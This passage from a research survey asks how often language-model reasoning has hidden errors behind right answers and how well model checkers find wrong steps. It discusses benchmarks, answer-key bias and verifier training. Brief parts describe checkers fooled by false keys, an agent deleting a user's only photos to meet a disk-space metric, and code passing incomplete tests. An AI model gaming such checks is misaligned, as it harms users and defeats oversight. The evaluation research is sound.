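The physics traces were tidy solutions, and those with a hidden error had a median of 10 steps. Models trained to reason at length produce much longer working, full of false starts. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the traces of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged about 456 segments on problems from the AIME. The trace error rate is almost useless for working this long. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 10-step solution contains an error about 10% of the time, but a 456-step one does so 99% of the time.

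For traces like these, asking whether the answer depends on the error is more informative. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues had language models divide 1,260 traces into segments, link each segment to the earlier ones it draws on, and judge whether each inference was correct. In the maths and science traces of three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not lead to a final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one.

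These are shares of wrong steps, so they can't be compared with the physics study's 15.6%, which is a share of traces. They also depend on how well a model found the links. Its F1 score was only 0.65 against links that people had drawn by hand, and each link it missed could make an error look unused when the answer depended on that error.

*Reasoning Jury* reports a similar pattern using a different method. Its panel of models found an average of 0.99 defects in each right-answer trace and rated 0.17 of them fatal, or about one in six. In wrong-answer traces, the averages were 4.86 defects and 2.31 fatal ones, or nearly half. Both studies fit the physics result that when the answer is right, the argument does not depend on most of the errors, though both used models as judges.

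### Small models, reference steps and other subjects

Other studies give rates that look comparable but measure different things.

*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) covers commonsense questions, such as where bees find the materials for honey. Seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters wrote the reasoning traces, and three of the researchers read 2,421 of them. They marked a trace as flawed if it misread the question, made a bad inference, or used a fact that was false or that nobody could verify. A plausible but unsupported claim would have passed under the physics rules.

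In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school maths, school science and questions that need facts from several documents. Three language models scored each reasoning step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. If one step is completely wrong and the rest are correct, a four-step trace counts as flawed because it scores 0.75, but a six-step trace does not because it scores 0.83.

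Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, scored 14 models' solutions to 150 maths problems against a short list of steps that people had written for each problem. Their formula is:

score = 10 × share of valid steps − length penalty − early-error penalty

The length penalty can reach 3 points and the early-error penalty 5. Right answers with a score of 3 or less count as "lucky guesses". If the list has five steps and a model writes ten, of which only the first is wrong, the solution gets 9 for its steps, loses 3 for its length and 5 for the early error, and ends with 1. It would count as a lucky guess even if the model had corrected the error in the next line. It would not count as one if the only wrong step came near the end.

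*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), an engineering benchmark that now covers models from 2026, uses a program to recalculate the arithmetic a model displays. The program flags any result that does not follow from the numbers before it, even if the only error is a wrongly rounded last digit. It does not flag a solution that applies the wrong law of physics but calculates correctly.

| Study | What counts as flawed | Who judged | Share of right answers |
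|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | Any error, including a missing justification that matters | Experts | 3.5–51.8%, by problem set |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement | Physicists, models and the lead author | 15.6% |
| Molfese and colleagues | A misreading, a false or unverifiable fact, or a bad inference | Three of the researchers | 14.7–24.0%, by question set |
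| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | Three language models | 50.2–69.3%, by model |
| Zheng, Zhai and colleagues | Score of 3 or less out of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro and a formula | 6.6% |
| Gull and colleagues | A displayed calculation that is wrong | A program | 0.6–23.2%, by model |

Two of these studies used GSM8K. Experts found errors in the reasoning behind 3.5% of the right answers, while Advani's language-model judges found flaws in 55.4%. The models tested differed somewhat, but both studies included small Qwen and Llama models, and a sixteenfold gap is hard to explain by the models alone. The judges were probably much stricter than the experts. They agreed with each other fairly well, but that does not show that a mathematician would agree with them.

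Molfese and colleagues describe the commonsense rates as the share of instances with a right answer and flawed reasoning, but they don't make clear whether this is a share of all traces or only of those with right answers. If it is a share of all traces, the rate among right answers is higher than the table shows.

They also had a model, o1-mini, apply the stricter standard to many more traces. Counting only right answers with sound reasoning cut the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 49.0% to 23.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.0% to 67.5%. If o1-mini's judgments are right, about half of the smaller model's right answers came with flawed reasoning, compared with about a sixth of the larger model's. But o1-mini wrongly rejected between 15% and 23% of the traces that people had labelled sound, and such errors could account for most of the larger model's drop.

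In the engineering results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.8% and 98.7% on final answers, but the program flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek's right answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Claude displayed more calculations and so had more chances to make a mistake, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. GLM-5.3 displayed slightly more calculations than Claude, and the program flagged only 1.8% of its right answers.

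A domain expert reviewed 189 of the flags and found that 171 were real slips. But in a separate set of solutions that experts had read line by line, the arithmetic check and a model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with right answers. The engineering rates therefore underestimate how many right answers come with at least one wrong step.

Some studies instead report the share of flawed traces that reach the right answer. *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, reports 49.5%. In some of these traces the model ignored the text and relied on a remembered fact that happened to match, and in others it corrected itself. The share of right answers that have flawed steps can be different, because it is a fraction of all right answers rather than of all flawed traces. In the physics study, 24 traces had both an error and a right answer, which is 22%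 of the 107 traces with an error but 16% of the 154 with a right answer.

### How far experts agree

All the human labels depend on experts seeing the same errors, and often they don't. Before the main physics study, Yeadon and colleagues trained six annotators with worked examples and a video, then had them label 18 traces independently. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was right in 93% of cases and on whether the trace contained an error in 86%. They named exactly the same step in only 43%, or 64% when the team also accepted neighbouring steps. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, which also determines whether many of the eight repaired errors count as errors.

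Even with 86% agreement between experts, many of the errors they report could be false alarms if real errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 right-answer traces contain a real error, and each expert catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the 90 sound ones. Each expert would then flag 12.5 traces on average, and 4.5 of them, more than a third, would be false alarms. Two such experts working independently would still agree on 88% of the traces. The pilot also included traces with wrong answers, which almost certainly contain an error, so agreement on right-answer traces alone was probably lower.

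In the main study, the physicists' labels and the models' labels agreed on whether an error existed for 79% of the traces that both had covered. When both marked a step as wrong, they marked the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for steps picked at random. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 hidden errors. He couldn't favour people over models because he didn't know which had produced each label, but the count still depends largely on his judgement.

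Molfese and colleagues report better agreement, with a kappa of 0.84 on 100 traces. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Their questions were easier, and the three annotators had designed the study themselves.

"Ground truth" in this field therefore depends on how a study handles disagreement. ProcessBench keeps only the solutions on which three experts agree, which gives cleaner labels but removes many of the hardest cases. The physics study keeps every trace and lets one person decide. Either choice changes the measured rate of right answers with wrong steps. Disagreement also affects how to grade a step checker. If two trained physicists pick the same step 43% of the time, a checker that matches the official step that often may be doing about as well as another physicist would.

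The official answers used to grade a model can themselves be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the physics questions closely and judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective in 16. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they used. Without these corrections, some sound traces would have counted as wrong, and a trace that repeated an official mistake would have counted as right.

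### A sample that would settle the rate

To measure the rate for current models, researchers would need a random sample of users' real questions in several subjects, with one trace per question. They would keep every trace and report the share of disputed ones separately. If a model produces long working and then a tidy solution, they would count the errors in each separately.

At least three experts would first work out or verify the answer, then independently read each trace that reached it. They would record whether the trace contains a false statement and, if so, whether the trace corrects it, whether the answer depends on it, and whether the argument holds without it. Readers could then calculate the rate using whichever definition matters to them.

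If about 1.3% of right answers have a broken argument, measuring that share to within half a percentage point would take about 2,000 right-answer traces. Models that are right 65% of the time, as in the physics study, would have to produce about 3,000 traces to yield that many. Each additional subject or model that needs its own figure would require another 3,000. Reading each right-answer trace three times would take 6,000 readings, compared with the 204 that the physicists in the 2026 study completed.

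To save time, one expert could read every trace, and others could reread all the traces the first expert flagged and a random sample of those the first expert passed. The researchers could also plant errors to estimate how many the readers miss. When Gull and colleagues had experts vet their engineering problems, they hid four defective problems among the 30 from each branch of engineering, and every expert rejected all four. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make, so readers who catch every planted error could still miss real ones.

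## Whether models can find a wrong step without knowing the answer

Having experts read every reasoning trace that people rely on would cost too much, so models will do most of the step checking. Their usefulness depends on whether they can find a wrong step without knowing the answer. Sound steps often matter most where there is no answer key, as with a new proof, an open research question or an unconfirmed diagnosis. A checker that finds errors only by comparing the conclusion with a key would not help in these cases.

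One way to check an answer without an answer key is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answer if the attempts disagree. But a model can repeat a mistake. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025), which used models from about 2023, describes a model that gave the wrong nationality for an actor in four of five attempts. Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers predicted wrong answers somewhat better, but this comparison can only flag a doubtful answer and doesn't identify the wrong step.

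### Olympiad solutions from 2025

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test checkers on difficult work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a checker can't rely on a remembered final answer.

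The team tested 29 checkers. The table shows six of them.

| Checker | Single steps: balanced accuracy | First error: balanced accuracy | First error: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 64.0% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 41.8% | 37.3% |

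Finding the first error was hard partly because of how the team asked for it. When GPT-5 and Gemini labelled every step and a program picked the first one labelled wrong, GPT-5's balanced accuracy on that task rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini's from 52.5% to 66.1%.

The PRM in the last row had an F1 of 78.3% on the same task in ProcessBench, but only 37.3% in Hard2Verify. This shows that a good score on older, easier solutions does little to predict performance on harder ones. Some of the fall may come from Hard2Verify's stricter standard, under which a step also fails if it isn't justified well enough.

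Weak checkers mostly failed by passing nearly everything. On single steps, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and an F1 of 24.7%, which together imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues noticed that the checkers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve such problems. A checker that can't work through a step probably accepts it by default when it is fluent and looks like ordinary mathematics, because the checker finds little to object to. In one proof by cases, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B passed the step.

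The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own steps. Each usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This standard is easy to meet, though, because a checker that passed every step would agree with the experts on 58% of them.

Moving gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised its F1 on single steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. A vote can't help much if the model misses the same error in most of its judgements.

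### Scores from 2026

Another way to combine judgements is to flag a step if any one judgement flags it. Suppose a checker has a 30% chance of detecting an error each time it reads a proof. Over eight readings, it has a 94% chance of detecting the error at least once. But if it also has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound step on each reading, that step has a 34% chance of being flagged at least once.

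In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) combined eight readings by GPT-5.4 mini in this way and caught about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. They also had the model rewrite each proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each block separately. This caught about as many wrong steps as reading the whole proof, with 28% fewer false flags per proof.

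Errors in real research papers were much harder to find. The team collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight readings, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may have been right, because authors don't disclose every mistake. Another test used 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors the referees had identified when it read the whole proof once, and 66% with the block method. About three-quarters of its objections were correct with either method.

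Formal tools can help too. *FaithSieve* breaks a proof into small steps and translates the suspicious ones into Lean. It uses Lean's result only if a model judges that the translation kept the premises, the conclusion and the direction of the inference. On 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict 72.3% of the time alone and 81.4% with *FaithSieve*. To be right, it had to accept a correct proof or identify the exact first error in a faulty one.

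A checker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and many benchmarks do not detect this. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a counting problem whose answer is 48. An untrained checker correctly rejected a solution that gave 54, but its explanation then gave the correct count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54, the answer it had just rejected.

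*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Experts labelled 888 university-level proofs written by models and explained the errors. Another model then judged whether each checker's reasons matched the experts' analysis, and its judgments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
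|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When the reasons counted towards the score, DeepSeek had the best F1, at 65.1%. Leading models in July 2026 therefore still accepted many flawed proofs. The scores probably understate how well the models do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which an earlier checker had given conflicting verdicts. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard check of the whole proof did better, catching 8 of the 10 invalid proofs in a set of 21 research-level proofs, but ten proofs are too few to compare with 888.

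### What happens when checkers know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested directly how much an answer key helps. They gave eight checkers the 237 physics traces described earlier, of which 83 had a wrong answer, 24 had a right answer but a hidden error, and 130 were sound. The checkers first read each trace without the answer. Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.5%, while the other six scored at most 64.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash erred in the opposite direction from GPT-4.1, flagging 94.5% of all traces. It therefore caught nearly every error but passed only 7.8% of the sound traces.

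The checkers then reread the traces with the correct answer, which the prompt described as certain. The prompt also included a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

| Average over eight checkers | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all traces | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, right-answer traces only | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Exact first error named | 26.1% | 37.9% |

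A program that read no steps, and flagged a trace whenever its final answer differed from the key, would have scored 88.8% while catching none of the hidden errors. The improvement in the first row therefore may not mean that the answer made the checkers much better at judging reasoning.

The gain came from the traces with wrong answers, where the checkers flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the errors. On traces with hidden errors, they flagged 8.3 points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.6 points fewer to 3.0 points more. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the answer helped with hidden errors, and 24 such traces are too few to establish that it did harm.

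When given the answer, the checkers also tended to place their flags later in the trace. They put 34.7% of the errors at a step after the true one, compared with 20.9% without the answer. They may have worked backwards from a conclusion that didn't match the answer, although the experiment doesn't test this.

### Swapping in a false answer

These comparisons involve different traces, and hidden errors may simply be harder to find. With seven of the checkers, Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept the traces the same and changed only the answer they presented as certain.

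In the first test, the checkers were given 82 traces with wrong answers and told that each answer was correct. They flagged these traces 65.9 points less often than when they had the true answer (interval 60.2 to 71.1). They also flagged them 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer, so the false answer made them overlook errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a checker had correctly identified the first error without being given an answer. The checker passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

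Strong checkers were not immune. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these traces without an answer and 19.2% with the false one.

In the second test, the checkers were given 50 sound traces and told that a different, wrong answer was correct. Flagging rose by 58.0 points (interval 45.1 to 69.9). In 82.9% of the new flags, the checker accounted for the supposedly wrong answer by blaming a sound step in the middle of the argument and not the conclusion.

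It is reasonable to trust a reliable answer key, since a final answer that differs from the key is good evidence of an error somewhere in the trace. But when a benchmark supplies the correct answer, a model can score well either by reading the argument or by comparing the two answers. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model can find errors without a key, when it would have to rely on reading the argument.

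Mistakes in the answer key, like those in the physics questions, make this worse. When a model repeats a mistake in the key, the checker is in the same position as in the first false-answer test. When a model labels training steps with the answer in view, as was done for Med-PRM, the labels may also reflect whether the conclusion is correct more than whether the step is sound.

Yeadon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a test in which the checker isn't given the answer, report results separately for traces that reach right and wrong answers, and score whether the checker identifies the wrong step. Another easy test is to give the checker the same trace with a false answer key. If its verdict often changes, its score depends heavily on the key.

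Even without the answer key, a strong checker may solve the question itself and compare its answer with the one given. Proofs are a better test because the problem usually states what to prove. A flawed proof then ends with the same conclusion as a sound one, so the checker has to find the fault in the argument. The scores on university-level proofs are therefore more relevant to open problems than scores on questions with a numerical answer.

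### Whether smaller models can check proofs

Automatic checking would be much cheaper if small models could do it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini.

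The smaller models were less consistent than the leading models. When they judged the same proof three times, they gave the same verdict each time up to 25% less often. They also accepted more flawed proofs, by an average of 13.3 points, while rejecting sound proofs about as often. Sometimes a small model repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it, or supplied an argument missing from the proof and then credited the proof with it.

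The team used this second habit in one of their prompts, where the model has to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found the error in all but a few of 140 flawed proofs at least once. But some of the prompts were too strict to use alone, and rejected up to 37.3% of the correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues had the model read each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted the proof if the model approved it at least eight times. On one of the three sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models. Different prompts apparently lead a model to notice different faults, which may be why this vote worked better than the vote among quick judgements on Hard2Verify. Prompt wording mattered for large models too. A strict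 step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected sound proofs.

The study graded verdicts on whole proofs, so it doesn't show that small models locate errors as well as large ones. It also covers only competition mathematics, which appears often in models' training data.

### Logic and science

Checkers do worse outside mathematics. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution, and the team kept only the solutions on which at least two agreed. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error.

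| Checker | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (average of nine areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3% | 37.4% |
| VersaPRM | 51.5% | 34.1% |

These scores come from runs with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised GPT-5.5's average to 58.9%, while Gemini's rose less, to 64.4%. VersaPRM, a small scorer that also trained on subjects outside mathematics, scored 44.3% in biology, against 33.6% for the much larger Qwen scorer. It did worse than the Qwen scorer in physics and chemistry, so wider training doesn't help equally in every subject.

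The two kinds of checker made different mistakes. In solutions with an error, the four best PRMs flagged an earlier, sound step 22.7% of the time and failed to flag the first error 52.7% of the time. For the four best general models, these rates were 28.6% and 26.6%. GPT-5.5 flagged an earlier, sound step in 41.7% of these solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining the two kinds might help, but they did not test this.

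### How DeepSeek trained a proof checker

General models learn to check reasoning mostly as a by-product of learning to solve problems. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues instead trained a verifier model specifically to check proofs without a reference solution. The second checker described earlier kept the verifier from reporting faults that weren't there.

The verifier next became the source of reward for a model that writes proofs. That model had to follow each proof with a review of its own work. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was:

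reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × rating of the review

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the model gets no reward when its own review rates the proof perfect, and 0.24 when its review also scores the proof 0 and is accurate. A correct proof with an accurate review gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing the proof's faults before submitting it, and the next most by reporting them.

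As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training labels. The team produced them automatically:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The second checker reviews each reported fault several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score survive this review, the proof gets that score.
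4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. But if no critique detects the fault in a proof, the procedure gives that proof a perfect score, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of fault.

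The contest results are good evidence that the method works on olympiad problems. The final model wrote many candidate proofs, criticised and revised them, and stopped when one passed all 64 of its own checks. Human experts then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. But the results cover a few dozen problems at most, and they don't show how often the checker accepts flawed proofs.

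### A theory of learning to check

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, studied mathematically what a checker can learn. In their model, the checker reads one trace at a time and names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. An expert then reveals the correct verdict. The checker flags too late if it passes the first wrong step, and too early if it rejects a correct step.

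Making sure a checker never accepts a wrong step can make it reject sound steps far more often. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for judging steps, and one of them always agrees with the expert. A checker that follows the majority of the rules that have not yet been wrong makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. To avoid ever accepting a wrong step, a checker must instead reject any step that even one remaining rule rejects. In the worst case, each mistake then eliminates only one rule, and the checker makes 1,023 mistakes.

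That worst case arises when each rule rejects exactly one trace and no two rules reject the same one. The cautious checker has to reject trace after trace. If it is allowed to flag too late once, it can approve every trace until it passes a bad one. That trace identifies the correct rule, so the checker makes no further mistakes.

Flagging too early is often less harmful, because the system can ask the model to try the step again. One of the paper's main theorems shows how much this can achieve. It makes these assumptions:

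- One of the candidate rules agrees perfectly with the expert.
- The expert can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps.
- On most problems, the model that writes the steps has at least some fixed chance of producing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct.
- The expert labels steps during training, and later problems come from the same source as the training problems.

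Under these conditions, a system can learn to combine the model with a checker so that it nearly always gives either a correct trace or "I don't know". The bound on its chance of giving a wrong trace depends on how often the learning method flags too late, and the chance is zero if the method never does.

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 0.1% chance of getting ten steps right in a row. If a perfect checker identifies each wrong step and the model can try each step up to ten times, that chance rises to about 99%.

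The theorem doesn't show that current checkers can do this. Its first assumption is that there is a perfect rule to learn, and the experiments give little reason to expect one for research mathematics or medicine. A correct step must also leave the problem solvable, so the expert has to judge progress as well as correctness. Balcan and colleagues also prove that, in general, training on examples from an expert checker is not enough. An expert never rejects a good step, so those examples don't show what the model writes after a mistaken rejection. The checker has to train on the traces that its own decisions produce.

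### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would measure whether checkers can find errors in reasoning about problems whose answers they don't have and can't work out. Researchers would commission new problems in mathematics and other subjects and keep the solutions private. They would first have each checker attempt every problem many times and record which ones it can solve. Other models would then write reasoning traces for the problems, and experts would label and explain every error.

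Hidden errors are the hardest part to collect. It takes about 385 of them to estimate the share a checker catches to within five percentage points. Finding that many at the rate in the physics study would require about 2,500 traces with right answers, or about 30,000 if only broken arguments count. Proof problems would require far fewer traces, because every flawed proof of a true statement reaches the stated conclusion.

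The checkers would read each trace without the answer. A checker would get credit only for naming the right step and giving the right reason, and the researchers would also report false alarms on sound traces. Experts who had not seen the labels would do the same task, since even trained physicists often disagree about exactly which step is wrong. For a subset of the traces with short answers, the researchers would supply true and false answers to measure how much each checker relies on them.

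The most informative comparison would be between problems a checker can solve and problems of similar length that it can't. If it catches errors about as often in both groups, and about as often as the experts do, automatic checking can be used on work without an answer key. If it catches them mainly in problems it can solve, it is probably solving the problem again and comparing the results, and will be least reliable on the problems it can't solve, where people most need it.

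## Which uses need sound steps

A checker that misses some errors can still be worth using if the errors it catches would have done enough harm. The harm a wrong step does depends on what people use the reasoning for. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues suggested, as a general rule, judging a system by its outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them is available, and by its process otherwise.

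A measure is reliable if its verdicts are right, and complete if it covers everything the user cares about. Reliability can fail even when every question has a known answer. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, ran an AI data-analysis system on 153 tasks with numerical answers, and had to separate its real mistakes from disagreements that the grading had created. For example, a program that compares answers as text would mark "25%" wrong if the answer key has 0.25.

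An exact measurement can still be incomplete. Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 gigabytes on a laptop. A program can measure the free space, but the agent could pass by deleting the only copy of the family photos, because the program doesn't check which files the agent deletes.

The user could add a rule about photos, and another rule after the next failure. Uesato and colleagues consider this remedy for systems that tamper with their own feedback, and object that it works only for tampering that people can detect. Small decisions that look harmless can together have a large effect that is hard to trace back to them. In addition, most of the evidence for outcome training comes from mathematics, which suits it best because a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong.

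### Five considerations

The first question in applying the rule is whether someone can check the answer before anyone relies on it. A developer who has an answer key during training can train on outcomes, but a user who asks new questions has no key and needs some way to judge the steps. The risk of an error in the steps is much higher without a key to rule out wrong answers. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 45% of all the traces contained an error, compared with 16% of those with right answers.

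Soundness also matters when someone will reuse the steps, because an error that was harmless in one solution, such as the extra factor that cancelled out in one of those physics traces, can do harm in the next. Readers may also need the steps to trust the answer. In question answering, for example, Uesato and colleagues say users find it hard to rely on a correct answer unless they can see its sources.

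The harm from an undetected error varies greatly, and it often falls on someone other than the person who decided not to check. If a tutoring company saves money by checking less, the errors it misses harm its pupils.

Some steps take effect before there is an answer to check. If the third step of a task deletes a folder, a check at the end of the task comes too late to prevent it. The check has to come after the model proposes the action and before the software carries it out.

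Checking takes time, and how much depends heavily on what the checker reports. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to look for mistakes in a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. Castillo-Ramirez needed only minutes to confirm a concrete objection, such as a lemma that fails for n = 2, but might have needed weeks to certify all the proofs in a single paper. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed.

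### When a checker is worth its cost

Take 1,000 traces with right answers. Suppose that 160 of them (16%) contain a hidden error and 13 (1.3%) contain one that breaks the argument, as in the physics study. An invented checker catches 60% of the faulty traces and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

faulty traces flagged = 160 × 0.60 = 96

sound traces flagged = 840 × 0.10 = 84

faulty traces missed = 160 − 96 = 64

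A person then has to review 180 flags, just over half of which are right. Of the 820 traces without a flag, 64 (about 8%) still contain an error, so a trace that passes the check is half as likely to contain an error as an unchecked one.

Let M be the cost of a missed error and R the cost of reviewing one trace. Assume that reviewers are always right and that running the checker is free. The checker catches 96 errors and requires 180 reviews, so it is worth using if M is more than about 1.9 times R. Reviewing all 1,000 traces would catch the other 64 errors but take another 820 reviews, which is worthwhile only if M is more than about 13 times R.

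The case for checking is much weaker if only broken arguments count. The checker would prevent about 8 misses on average but produce the same 180 flags, because it doesn't separate errors that matter from those that don't. M would have to be at least 23 times R to justify the checker, and about 158 times R to justify reading everything.

The table shows the total cost of each policy when a review costs £10.

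| Cost of a missed error | Errors that count | Check nothing | Review the flags | Read every trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | Any false statement | £800 | £2,120 | £10,000 |
| £50 | Any false statement | £8,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| £500 | Any false statement | £80,000 | £33,800 | £10,000 |
| £500 | Broken arguments only | £6,500 | £4,400 | £10,000 |

Cheaper reviews also change the result. If every flag came with a concrete objection that cost only £2 to confirm, reviewing the flags would cost £680 in the first row, less than checking nothing. But reviewers make mistakes, and even trained physicists often disagree about which step is wrong, so checking helps less than these figures suggest.

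### Arithmetic and code

If an arithmetic problem has a known answer and the user wants only the number, comparing the model's answer with the key is enough. Nobody reuses the steps, and the comparison takes almost no effort. This check is not enough if the developer then sells the model as a tutor, because training on final answers also rewards unsound reasoning that happens to end correctly.

Tests make code nearly as easy to check. A false remark in the reasoning trace does no harm if the program works, because people run only the program. The main weakness of tests is that they are incomplete. For example, a prime-number checker that always answers "no" will pass if none of the test numbers is prime. In *ANCHOR*'s software projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks but met every item on the checklist in only 19.0%. The model that writes the code should therefore not also write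 the tests, and a person should read the parts that tests cover poorly, such as password handling.

### Mathematical proof

Proofs are different because the problem often states the conclusion and the solver has to supply the steps. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In the project's second test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems on ten problems, and 30 experts graded the 39 solutions. Two or three experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

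A solution could pass with a minor error, meaning one that the referees were confident a mathematician in the field could fix without anyone needing to review the correction. By this standard, at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Some cases were hard to judge, and *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven". Barkallah and colleagues built their test of proof checkers from 16 of the solutions and counted 24 errors in 13 of them.

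The referees often found that a solution treated routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One solution to a probability problem relied on a comparison theorem attributed to earlier papers. The theorem did not seem to be in those papers, and the referees found a counterexample to it. Most lines in such a proof may be correct, so the share of sound steps is a poor measure of its worth.

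Correctness was also an incomplete measure of a solution's quality. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a proof published by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One solution followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, but never cited it. The referees passed it with minor revisions because they gave most weight to correctness, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately.

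More computing produced more solutions but cost more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the system with the best score, which calls several models repeatedly. The system solved six of the nine problems in the paper's analysis, while a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, and the single query cost about $12. Human checking also remained a bottleneck. In Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Abouzaid names "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings.

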